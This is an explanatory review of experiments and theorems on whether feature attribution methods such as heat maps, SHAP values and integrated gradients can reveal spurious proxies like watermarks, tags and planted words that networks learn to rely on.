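A model may ignore a planted proxy if the original evidence is good enough. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) trained a network on an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label. The network could classify the pictures from either the background or the animal alone, so nobody could show that a heat map highlighting the animal was wrong.

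They therefore remove the original evidence by keeping each picture's label with probability $r$ and otherwise switching it to the other class. Without the proxy, no classifier's expected accuracy can exceed $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random and the limit is 50 percent. They then add a watermark to every picture whose new label is positive. A network that gets 95 percent of new pictures right must be using the watermark.

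Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, check for reliance by editing images. They planted proxies in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, each time in a single class. Their networks sorted the hand X-rays into five age groups, and the class with the proxy was pre-puberty. To test a network $f$, they take images without the proxy that $f$ assigns to other classes, add the proxy, and count how many switch to the proxy's class $j$:

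$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with proxy}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

If pasting a hospital tag onto 100 such X-rays changed the network's answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score would be 0.9. The score comes from repeating a confirming edit over many images. Adebayo and colleagues call a network spurious if it scores above 0.85 for a planted proxy, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for every proxy and class. These definitions leave out networks that score between the two cut-offs, although partial reliance, as with the horse tag, may be common in practice.

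### Tags, stripes and blur

The planted proxies were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues tested plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network). They compared heat maps by structural similarity, a measure of visual likeness that equals 1 for identical images. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

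When the proxy is known, they compare the spurious network's heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the proxy. When it is unknown, they assume the auditor has only ordinary images, and they compare the spurious network's maps of those images with a normal network's. If the maps look alike, they would not alert the auditor to the proxy. To test for false alarms, they run a normal network on images that contain the proxy and measure how closely its maps resemble the spurious network's maps or the ideal map.

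The table gives the similarity to the ideal map for images with a tag.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

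On the hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that ignored it. An auditor with only one network and one map would find it hard to tell whether that network relied on the tag. On the dog photographs, the gap almost disappeared, and plain-gradient maps suggested more reliance on the tag in the networks that ignored it than in those that relied on it.

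When only untagged hand X-rays were used, the maps of spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown proxy. The lower figures support this only weakly, because they show that the maps did differ. Interpreting them requires knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ. But an auditor seldom has a second network for comparison.

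Blur was harder to find, even when it was known. On the hand X-rays, the attribution maps' similarity to the ideal map fell to 0.13–0.21, although the networks relied on the blur. The size of this failure is uncertain because the paper's appendix also gives similarities of 0.49–0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

The similarity measure has its own problems. The ideal map highlights only the tag, but a tagged hand still contains real evidence of age, and the network may use both. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) applied the measure to invented heat maps for pictures of simple shapes. Perfect maps scored 1.000 for a known proxy, but maps of noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the scale evidently depends on the pictures and settings, and a score such as 0.65 means little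 on its own.

Zhou and colleagues avoid this by measuring the share of attribution that falls inside the region $F$ where they altered the pictures:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. They trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species after assigning labels by coin toss. Each network's pictures had a watermark, blur, pixel noise or a change of brightness or hue. The 70 networks that exceeded 95 percent accuracy had to be relying almost entirely on the altered region, so the share should have been close to 1. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP values did best, with an average share of 69 percent when the region covered 40 percent of the picture. Random scores would have put 40 percent there.

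The methods often detected the presence of a watermark but not its absence, which these networks could use as evidence for the negative class. No method reliably found fainter alterations, where attribution might be most useful because people are less likely to spot them unaided.

Zhou and colleagues also tested partial reliance by raising $r$, so that the birds themselves became informative again. They treated the altered region and the rest of the picture as two players and used accuracy as the payoff. A perfect network scores 1 with the altered region, whether or not it sees the rest, and 0.5 with nothing. With only the rest, it scores at most $r$. The Shapley value of the altered region is then at least

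$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - r).$$

The two players' values add up to 0.5, so the altered region should get a share of at least $1.5 - r$, or 70 percent when $r = 0.8$. SHAP values for watermarks fell as expected when $r$ rose, but most other combinations of method and alteration showed no such trend. This test is less conclusive than the one with random labels, because the expected share is about accuracy over a whole dataset while an attribution explains one output.

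### Planted words

Proxies are easier to plant cleanly in text, because experimenters can invent words that occur nowhere else. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented words to film reviews and to Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In another, the order of two words determined the label, and neither word had any effect alone. To discourage the model from treating every text with an invented word as special, they also added just one of the two words to some ordinary examples without changing the labels.

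Models trained on these data correctly classified at least 99.7 percent of new examples containing the proxy, while models trained on the original data got 50 percent of them right. The proxy was therefore necessary and sufficient for success on those examples. The researchers then ranked the words by attribution score and measured precision, the share of the $k$ planted words that appeared among the top $k$.

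*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a summary of the same work, gives results for BERT, a widely used language model, with the ordered pair in short film reviews. Precision was 0.31 for multiplying each word's gradient by the word's numerical representation, 0.71 for integrated gradients, and 0.78 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the text. Using only the size of the gradient gave a precision of 1.00, although some researchers had dismissed this method as too simple.

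The gradient's size may not be the best choice in other settings, because a method that worked for BERT could fail for another type of network. Results also depended on the length of the texts and on details such as how the program combined a gradient's components into one score. Most methods easily found single planted words. The precision measure also had no matching measure of false alarms. Invented words are conspicuous, and a model that ignored them might still have large gradients there.

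Zhou and colleagues used ordinary words instead. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. Their networks exceeded 97 percent accuracy, which they could reach only by using the articles. Some researchers treat a network's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each word, as attribution scores. The articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received an average of 10.3 percent of the attention over 11 training runs, so an auditor looking at the weights would probably have missed them.

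Networks designed to select a few words and classify the review from those alone did much better, and most selected almost only articles. But when only half of each review contained informative articles, some networks also selected articles from the other half, which were unrelated to the label.

### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use explanations to recognise a faulty model. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked them to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible proxies and gave the other no hint.

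Some participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps. Others saw the training examples that most influenced an output, or concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names, such as a tag. To compute a concept score, someone collects images with the tag, finds a direction in the network's activations that separates them from other images, and measures how sensitive the class score is to that direction. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives median recommendations.

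| Explanation | Sound model, no hint | Faulty model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Faulty model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led participants to reject the faulty model unless they had a hint, and even then only concept scores did. Concept scores require someone to name the proxy first, so they cannot uncover one that nobody suspects.

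Heat maps still helped somewhat. With or without a hint, the median rating from people who saw them was one point lower for the faulty model than for the sound one, whereas people without explanations rated the faulty model at least as highly as the sound one. The maps made people more doubtful of the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. Heat maps had likewise helped only some of the students in Greydanus and colleagues' study.

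Adebayo and colleagues advise auditors who suspect a proxy to use images that contain it, and to explain the score for the class they think the proxy indicates. If an auditor inspects only images of hands without the tag, or explains the score for another age group, the attribution map may look normal even though the network relies on the tag.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A heat map may highlight something the network has not learned to use as evidence. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli made images from two blocks placed in random order, one containing a handwritten digit and the other a fixed pattern that carried no information about the class. In ordinary networks, the gradients were large in both blocks. The researchers attribute this to leakage, in which the gradients for one image also highlight places where the digit appears in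 other images. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the input had large gradients only at the digit.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested for false alarms with watermarks, the best-known kind of visual proxy. They made three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog pictures. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats. The third version had no watermarks.

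Networks trained on the confounded pictures learned to use the watermark. On similarly confounded test pictures, they ranked a random dog above a random cat 92 percent of the time, but this fell to 79 percent when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the balanced pictures scored about 89 percent on all the test sets. If heat maps reflected what the networks had learned, the watermark should have been much brighter in the maps for networks trained on the confounded pictures.

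The researchers compared the average importance of the watermark's pixels $W$ with the average over all $D$ pixels in the picture:

$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W}|a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|a_i|}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution score of pixel $i$, and a result of 2 means the watermark's pixels received twice the average importance. They computed this measure for integrated gradients, an approximation of SHAP values, an older gradient method called deconvolution, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The αβ version of LRP treats positive and negative contributions separately. The table gives results for pictures of cats.

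| Watermark in training | Watermark on test picture | Integrated gradients | LRP, ε version | LRP, αβ version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | Yes | 1.89 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Equally on both | Yes | 1.72 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Never | Yes | 2.44 | 2.32 | 3.18 |
| Mostly on dogs | No | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| Equally on both | No | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Never | No | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.13 |

The five methods gave the watermark about twice the average importance whether or not the network had learned to use it. The watermark's presence on the test picture explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in relative importance, while whether it had been informative in training (the confounded version) or not (the balanced version) explained at most 3 percent. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave the watermark on cat pictures 1.79 times the average importance. Clark and colleagues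 conclude that the heat maps mainly reflected how conspicuous the watermark was.

The networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most importance, but this is not necessarily an error. Their ranking accuracy fell from 89.8 to 87.1 percent when half the test pictures had the watermark, so it did affect their outputs. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption about proxies added only at test time, such as a bright pixel in the corner of an image. It counts any attribution to such a proxy as a mistake because the model cannot have learned to use it, and it reports that LIME and SHAP are prone to this mistake. But an unfamiliar object can change a network's output even if the network never learned to use it, and an attribution method should then give the object some credit.

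The balanced networks are a better test of false alarms because the watermark hardly affected their accuracy. But even these networks may have processed the watermark to correct for its effect on the pixels underneath, which would make the watermark a suppressor variable.

The 3 percent figure also understates how much training mattered for watermarked pictures, because Clark and colleagues calculated it from test pictures with and without the watermark, and training made little difference to those without one. A rough calculation from their published means and standard errors suggests that, among watermarked cats alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains 10 to 20 percent of the variation for every method except deconvolution. That is enough to detect a difference between groups of networks, but too little for an auditor to judge one network from one heat map.

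### Brightness and baselines

To find out what made the watermark stand out, Clark and colleagues reversed the usual colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. They then retrained the networks, which performed about as well as before. The pictures looked the same to a person, but the bright watermark now consisted of low numbers.

With the approximated SHAP values and the ε version of LRP, adding a watermark now reduced the relative importance of the watermarked area. Integrated gradients gave the same result for networks trained on data that included watermarks. Deconvolution and the αβ version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, perhaps because they respond more to sharp edges.

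The baseline probably explains much of this reversal. Integrated gradients use an input of zeros as the baseline by default. Under the usual encoding, that is a black image, so bright pixels are far from it and can receive high scores. When the encoding is reversed, zeros stand for white, so a bright watermark is close to the baseline. The ε version of LRP has a similar implicit reference point. If this explanation is right, part of the problem comes from a default that an auditor can change.

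A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and altered the lightness of whole pictures. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures ranked them correctly 97 percent of the time, but only 64 percent when lightness no longer matched the class. The networks clearly relied on lightness, so a dark picture should have counted as strong evidence for an animal.

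Yet every method except deconvolution gave lightness less importance in darkened pictures and more in brightened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. As with the patient whose blood sugar reading was zero, darkness contributes little to the explanation when the baseline is black. Deconvolution behaved as a reliable method should, giving lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, and only for the networks that had learned to use lightness. But it did no better than the other methods with watermarks.

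An auditor who suspects a watermark can choose a more suitable baseline, namely the same picture without the watermark. Pixels outside the watermark then equal their baseline values and receive no attribution from integrated gradients. By completeness, the scores inside it sum to

$$F(\text{picture with watermark}) - F(\text{picture without watermark}).$$

The auditor could have measured this total effect with a confirming edit, which takes two runs of the network. The attribution adds only how the effect divides among the watermark's pixels.

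### What absolute, relative scores can miss

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution score, so their measure ignores whether the watermark counted as evidence for a dog or for a cat. Suppose a watermark has two pixels. In one network, each contributes 1.5 towards "dog", so the signed total is 3. In another, one contributes 1.5 and the other −1.5, so the signed total is 0. The absolute total is 3 in both, although the watermark as a whole changes only the first network's output. Signed totals might have separated the confounded networks from the balanced ones better, because the watermark should usually have favoured "dog" in the confounded networks and had no consistent direction in the balanced ones.

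Dividing by the average score for the whole picture also removes information about the size of the effect. A network with an average score of 0.2 on the watermark and 0.1 overall gets a relative importance of 2. So does a network with averages of 0.02 and 0.01, although its scores are a tenth as large.

These choices are still suitable for testing what an auditor would notice. Programs often scale a heat map's colours to the range of scores in that picture, so a person sees which areas are bright relative to the rest. The results are therefore good evidence that people can misread such maps, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about what the network learned.

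Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested one standard type of network with default settings and did not control how informative the cats and dogs themselves were. They did not test occlusion, an attribution method that does not multiply by pixel brightness.

### Differences that a program can detect

Cardozo and colleagues tested whether a program, rather than a person, could use the heat maps, and got more favourable results. They planted a small square, a vertical stripe or noise in pictures of simple shapes. For each proxy, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on heat maps from 70 networks of each kind to predict from a single map whether the network relied on the proxy, and tested it on maps from the remaining 60 networks. The classifier's accuracy on these maps is called the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing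 would give 50 percent.

The table gives results for integrated gradients on flat and three-dimensional shapes. "Unrelated pictures" did not contain the proxy and came from classes that the proxy did not indicate.

| Proxy | Flat shapes, all pictures | Flat shapes, unrelated pictures | 3D shapes, all pictures | 3D shapes, unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
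| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The classifier did better than chance in every test and was almost perfect on the three-dimensional shapes. It succeeded even on unrelated pictures, where Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the heat maps that would alert a person. Learning a proxy for one class had evidently changed how the networks processed the other classes.

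This contradicts the strongest reading of Adebayo and colleagues' result, which is that maps of ordinary images contain no sign of an unknown proxy. But it does not give an auditor a way to find one. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each proxy, using networks they already knew to be faulty or sound. An auditor would need a similar collection of networks, and a classifier trained on stripes might not detect reliance on a watermark. The classifier's output would also not identify the proxy. The classifier might even be detecting some other effect of the altered training data, since the two kinds of network differed in more than their reliance on the proxy.

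### What this means for the case studies

Clark and colleagues call on researchers to re-examine successful uses of attribution, including the discovery of the horse tag. They are right that a bright tag in a heat map does not show that a network relies on it. For example, the garbage truck watermark that Anders and colleagues studied was bright in the heat map but had little effect when they added it to other pictures. The claim that the COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP relied on annotations also deserves more doubt. The evidence came mainly from attribution, and these methods tend to highlight features like bright text on a dark X-ray anyway.

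The horse tag is a stronger case because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing the pictures. Their second network's heat map also highlighted other things, so the tag's appearance alone cannot explain why it was bright in the first network's map. But the two networks were very different types, which may also have affected the maps.

Greydanus and colleagues' experiment is a closer comparison, because both sets of agents had hint pixels on the screen and the maps still differed between the two sets. The researchers made those maps with occlusion and did not divide the scores by the average for the picture. This suggests that the failures with watermarks depend partly on the method, although one proxy in three games is limited evidence for preferring occlusion in general.

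Confirming edits are thus evidence that the best case studies are not false alarms, but they do not reveal proxies that attribution missed. Proxies like the blurred backgrounds, altered hues and faint noise that attribution failed to locate would never have become case studies. Planted proxies may even make detection look easier than it is, because most predict the label almost perfectly and come from a short list that the experimenters know in advance, while a natural proxy may be weak and mixed with legitimate evidence.

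Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen method before an audit by training a model that must rely on a known feature and checking whether the method highlights it. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that developers should also train a second model that has seen the same feature but has no reason to use it. If the two models' heat maps look alike, the method cannot show whether a model relies on that kind of feature. Training two extra models takes little compute for a small image classifier, but it may take too much for a large language model.

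## What theory says attribution can and cannot decide

Experiments with planted proxies test particular methods on particular networks, so a method that failed in one experiment might still work elsewhere. A theorem can cover every method with certain properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove one for methods that are both complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP values. They show that if a model could have learned almost any function, scores from these methods can be no better than guessing for some questions about its behaviour, such as whether it responds to a feature it should ignore.

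### Different models with the same score

Complete scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Linearity concerns models without interactions, which just add up a separate contribution $f_j(x_j)$ from each feature. A method is linear if, for such a model, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own contribution. Together, the two properties leave only one possible score:

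$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big],$$

where $X_j$ is the feature's value in the baseline and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the baseline if it contains several inputs. The score depends on the contribution at the input and at the baseline. It does not depend on what happens if the feature changes slightly.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether adding or removing up to 50 words would change the reward of a 500-word answer. The baseline is a 100-word answer. The table gives the reward for length in two invented reward models, and the reward changes linearly between the listed lengths.

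| Reward model | 100 words | 450 words | 500 words | 550 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steep | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Length scores 0 in both models, because the reward at 500 words equals the reward at 100. Yet near 500 words, each extra word raises the reward by 0.01 in the steep model and has no effect in the flat one. The opposite error is just as easy to produce. In the reward model where the reward stops rising with length at 300 words, length scores 2, although adding or removing 50 words would not change the reward for a 500-word answer.

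The proof generalises this example. For any behaviour near the input and any score, one can build a model that has both. The model follows the chosen behaviour near the input and continues in straight lines outside that range. Changing the slope of those lines changes the baseline average without affecting anything near the input, so some slope produces the chosen score. A model that relies on a feature and a model that ignores it can therefore have the same score.

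The construction works only if some of the baseline lies outside the range the auditor is asking about, since otherwise tilting the lines would not affect the score. The class of possible models must also contain functions that have the chosen behaviour near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can compute such functions, but linear models cannot, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

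Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a rule that looks at the scores and decides whether to flag the model. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of flagging a model that responds to the feature, and specificity is its chance of clearing a model that does not. Each is the worst case over all models of that kind. For every rule that uses only complete and linear scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

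A coin toss has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, while flagging every model gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule can guarantee a better combination, because any rule is as likely to flag the flat reward model as the steep one. The theorem also covers groups of features, so scoring several pixels together does not avoid this limit.

### How much the worst case matters

A guarantee about the worst case says little about typical models, and training might rarely produce functions like the steep one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate an average over a very simple family of models, including $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input is 1. The slope there is $2a - 1$, so increasing the input raises the output if $a$ is above 0.5. If the baseline values average zero and their squares average $m$, the score is $a(1-m) -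 1$. With $m$ between 0.5 and 1, the score is positive only when $a$ exceeds some number larger than 2. For every $a$ from 0.5 to 2, the slope is positive and the score is negative. About 29 percent of the models fall in that range. (The published proof uses the condition that the baseline averages zero, although the statement of the result omits it.)

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether a network responded to a feature by varying that feature by up to a tenth of its range and measuring how much the output changed. SHAP values and integrated gradients were little better than guessing at predicting the result in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

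The image result is less relevant to proxies than it looks because each feature was a single pixel, while an auditor who suspects a watermark wants to know the effect of the whole mark. If the baseline is the same picture without the watermark, the scores sum to that effect. The theorem allows this because the range in question then includes the baseline. It rules out using a distant baseline, such as a black image, to infer how the model responds to smaller changes.

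### Repeated queries and simpler models

An auditor can answer many of these questions by running the model on altered inputs. Scoring the same answer at a few other lengths is enough to test the steep reward model. The auditor needs some limit on how abruptly the output can change, because otherwise a narrow spike could lie between the tested values.

Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of the feature, and the auditor tests $n$ random values from a range of width $\delta$. If the output changes by $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, it must also differ from its original value over a stretch around that point. Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of hitting the stretch at least once as

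$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

If a reward changes by at most 0.02 per word and its largest change over a 100-word range is 0.5, each query has a 50 percent chance of revealing the change. Ten queries reveal it 99.9 percent of the time. If the largest change comes at the end of the range, only half of the stretch where a query would reveal it lies inside the range, and ten queries reveal it 94 percent of the time. A model that ignores the feature never triggers a false alarm. The same limit on steepness would not fix the attribution scores, because the flat and steep reward models both change by at most 0.01 per word and so already meet it.

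An auditor needs many more runs of the model when several features have to change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1 percent change in output more than 90 percent of the time. This assumes that the model is smooth and that each pixel can change by 5 percent. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this search is practical only if the auditor already knows roughly where to look. A confirming edit avoids most of these runs by testing one specific change, such as removing the whole watermark.

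Limits on the model can also make the explanations themselves useful. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of a prediction informative if it narrows down what the model might predict for a random sample of other inputs more than the prediction alone does. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general but informative if both the slope and the curvature are low.

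To see why curvature matters, suppose the gradient for length is 0.01 at 500 words and can change by at most 0.00005 with each extra word. Adding 100 words must then raise the reward by at least

$$0.01 \times 100 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.00005 \times 100^2 = 0.75.$$

Without the limit, the reward could start falling after the next word. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly describes small enough changes. The two claims are compatible because how small a change must be depends on the model.

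Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have informative explanations for every input only if the model is already simple. Their proofs support one version of this for tabular data, and the negative results still hold if an auditor collects any finite number of explanations. They count an explanation as informative even if it rules out very little, so an informative explanation may still not settle whether a model relies on a proxy. Auditors also face a practical difficulty because nobody normally knows a tight limit on the curvature of a large network.

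### Features that help without carrying information

A feature can have a large score, and really affect the output, without being a proxy. Suppose a model has to recover a target $s$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One input is the target mixed with noise, $s + n$. The other is the noise alone, $n$. The best model subtracts the noise:

$$f = (s + n) - n = s.$$

If $s$ is 1 and $n$ is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the mixed input a score of 4 and the noise input a score of −3. If $s$ is −1 and $n$ is 3, the scores are 2 and −3, so the noise input's score is larger in magnitude, even though knowing $n$ alone would not help predict $s$.

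Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. It improves the prediction by cancelling something unwanted in another input. If $n$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the sign of the mixed input alone gives the right answer about 63 percent of the time. The noise input alone gives 50 percent, and the two together give 100 percent.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, extend the example to noise that is correlated between the inputs but not identical. With $c$ the correlation and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the standard deviations of the noise in the mixed input and the suppressor, the best model's weights satisfy

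$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

When the correlation is 0.8 and the mixed input has three times as much noise, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the only input that carries information, so looking only at the highest-scoring features would not filter it out. Wilming and colleagues show that gradients, LIME, SHAP values and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score. So does permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy.

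Some other measures give the suppressor exactly zero. The simplest is the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the example, the output is $s$, which is independent of $n$, so the covariance between them is zero. But this measure has the opposite weakness. It can give a high score to an input the model ignores if that input is correlated with one the model uses.

Wilming and colleagues define an important feature as one with a statistical association with the target. By that definition the suppressor's score is an error, although it correctly shows that the model responds to the input. A confirming edit also shows only that the model responds. For example, changing the noise input from 3 to 0 while leaving the mixed input at 4 moves the output from 1 to 4. This could be mistaken for strong evidence of a proxy, so an auditor also has to check in the data whether the feature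 is associated with the target.

A developer who mistook the noise input, a suppressor, for a proxy and removed it would reduce accuracy from 100 to 63 percent. The same error could mislead an audit for discrimination. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that a protected attribute, such as gender, can receive a high score because the model uses it to correct another measurement that differs between groups, rather than to predict the outcome.

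*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that various attribution methods failed to reject suppressors in simulations, but that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields. It recommends running simulations with realistic data for each application. The watermark that Clark and colleagues added equally often to cat and dog images may have been a suppressor.

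### A proxy copied into ten inputs

Attribution can also make a large proxy look small. Suppose a model has one legitimate input, $g$, and ten inputs $p_1, \dots, p_{10}$ that all copy the same proxy:

$$f = 0.3\,g + 0.7 \times \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_{10}}{10}.$$

When every input is 1, the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, $g$ scores 0.3 and each of the ten copies of the proxy scores 0.07. Gradients, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give these scores because the model is linear. $g$ ranks first among the eleven inputs, with more than four times the score of any other, although the copies together supply 70 percent of the output.

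Each score in the list is correct, but the ranking is misleading because it compares one whole source of information with tenths of another. Three copies would be enough to put $g$ first, since each would score about 0.23. With a thousand copies, each would score 0.0007, and a heat map would probably show them as background.

Now replace the mean with a maximum, so that one copy is enough for the full effect:

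$$f = 0.3\,g + 0.7 \times \max(p_1, \dots, p_{10}).$$

Removing any one copy leaves the output at 1, because the other nine remain. Shapley values do better because they give each copy 0.07. The first copy added raises the output by 0.7, the rest add nothing, and each copy is first in a tenth of the orders. In both models, only removing all ten copies lowers the output by the full 0.7.

| Measurement | Mean of the copies | Maximum of the copies |
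|---|---|---|
| Score of $g$ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Drop in output when one copy is removed | 0.07 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each copy | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Drop in output when all ten copies are removed | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rise in output when one copy is added to an input with none | 0.07 | 0.7 |

The last row suggests testing a suspected proxy by adding it as well as by removing it. In the model with the maximum, adding one copy to an example that lacks the proxy produces the full response, while deleting one copy from an example that has all ten produces none. In the model with the mean, neither edit reveals much unless the auditor changes many copies at once.

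Integrated gradients have a further problem with the maximum. All ten copies are tied at every point on the line from the baseline to the input, and the maximum has no single gradient at a tie. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof that integrated gradients are guaranteed to be complete only under extra conditions, such as the function having a gradient at almost every point on the line. In practice, the scores depend on how the software handles ties. It might split the credit equally or give all 0.7 to one copy. If one copy had the value 1.01 instead of 1, it would be the largest all along the line and get all the credit.

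Adding up the copies' scores would solve the problem in these examples, because the total is 0.7 whether the model uses the mean or the maximum. But the auditor has to know which inputs to group. Eleven inputs form 2,047 possible groups, and a thousand inputs form about $10^{301}$.

Averaging scores over many examples does not remove the need to find the right group. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes the common practice of averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discarding features with small averages. In the model with the mean, if each input is 0 or 1 equally often and the method fills in missing features with their average, the average absolute score is 0.15 for $g$ and 0.035 for each copy. A developer who discarded everything below 0.05 would delete all ten copies, which together determine most of the output. In the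 model with the maximum, deleting any one copy would change no prediction on this data, but deleting all ten would, so features that are safe to discard one at a time may not be safe to discard together.

### Equally good models with different rankings

If the ten copies always agree in the training data, the data cannot determine how a model should divide its weight among them. The model

$$f = 0.3\,g + 0.7\,p_1$$

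gives the same outputs as the model with the mean on every example in the data. Yet here $p_1$ scores 0.7 and ranks first. Another training run might put all the weight on $p_2$. Which feature ranks first can therefore depend on chance details of training, even when the models perform identically.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when correlated features have the Rashomon property, meaning that the first feature of a pair has the higher attribution score in some models and the second has the higher score in others. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher score in the model. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties (this differs from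 completeness of scores).

The proof is short. For two such features, $j$ and $k$, a complete ranking must put one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking must then put $j$ above $k$ for every model. But some model gives $k$ the higher score, and a faithful ranking of that model would put $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. The researchers have also checked the proof by computer.

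The theorem depends almost entirely on the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues argue that this property is inevitable if the two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure favours neither. Swapping the features in any model then gives an equally good model with the scores swapped, and random training is equally likely to produce either one. Correlation alone does not guarantee the property, because if two features have a correlation of 0.9 but only one affects the target, models trained on enough data may all rank that one first. The theorem therefore applies most clearly to near-duplicates, such as two measurements of the same quantity or several traces of the same proxy.

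Unstable rankings seem to be common. Caraker and colleagues report them in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. In a breast cancer dataset, retraining reversed the order of one pair of features 48 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.
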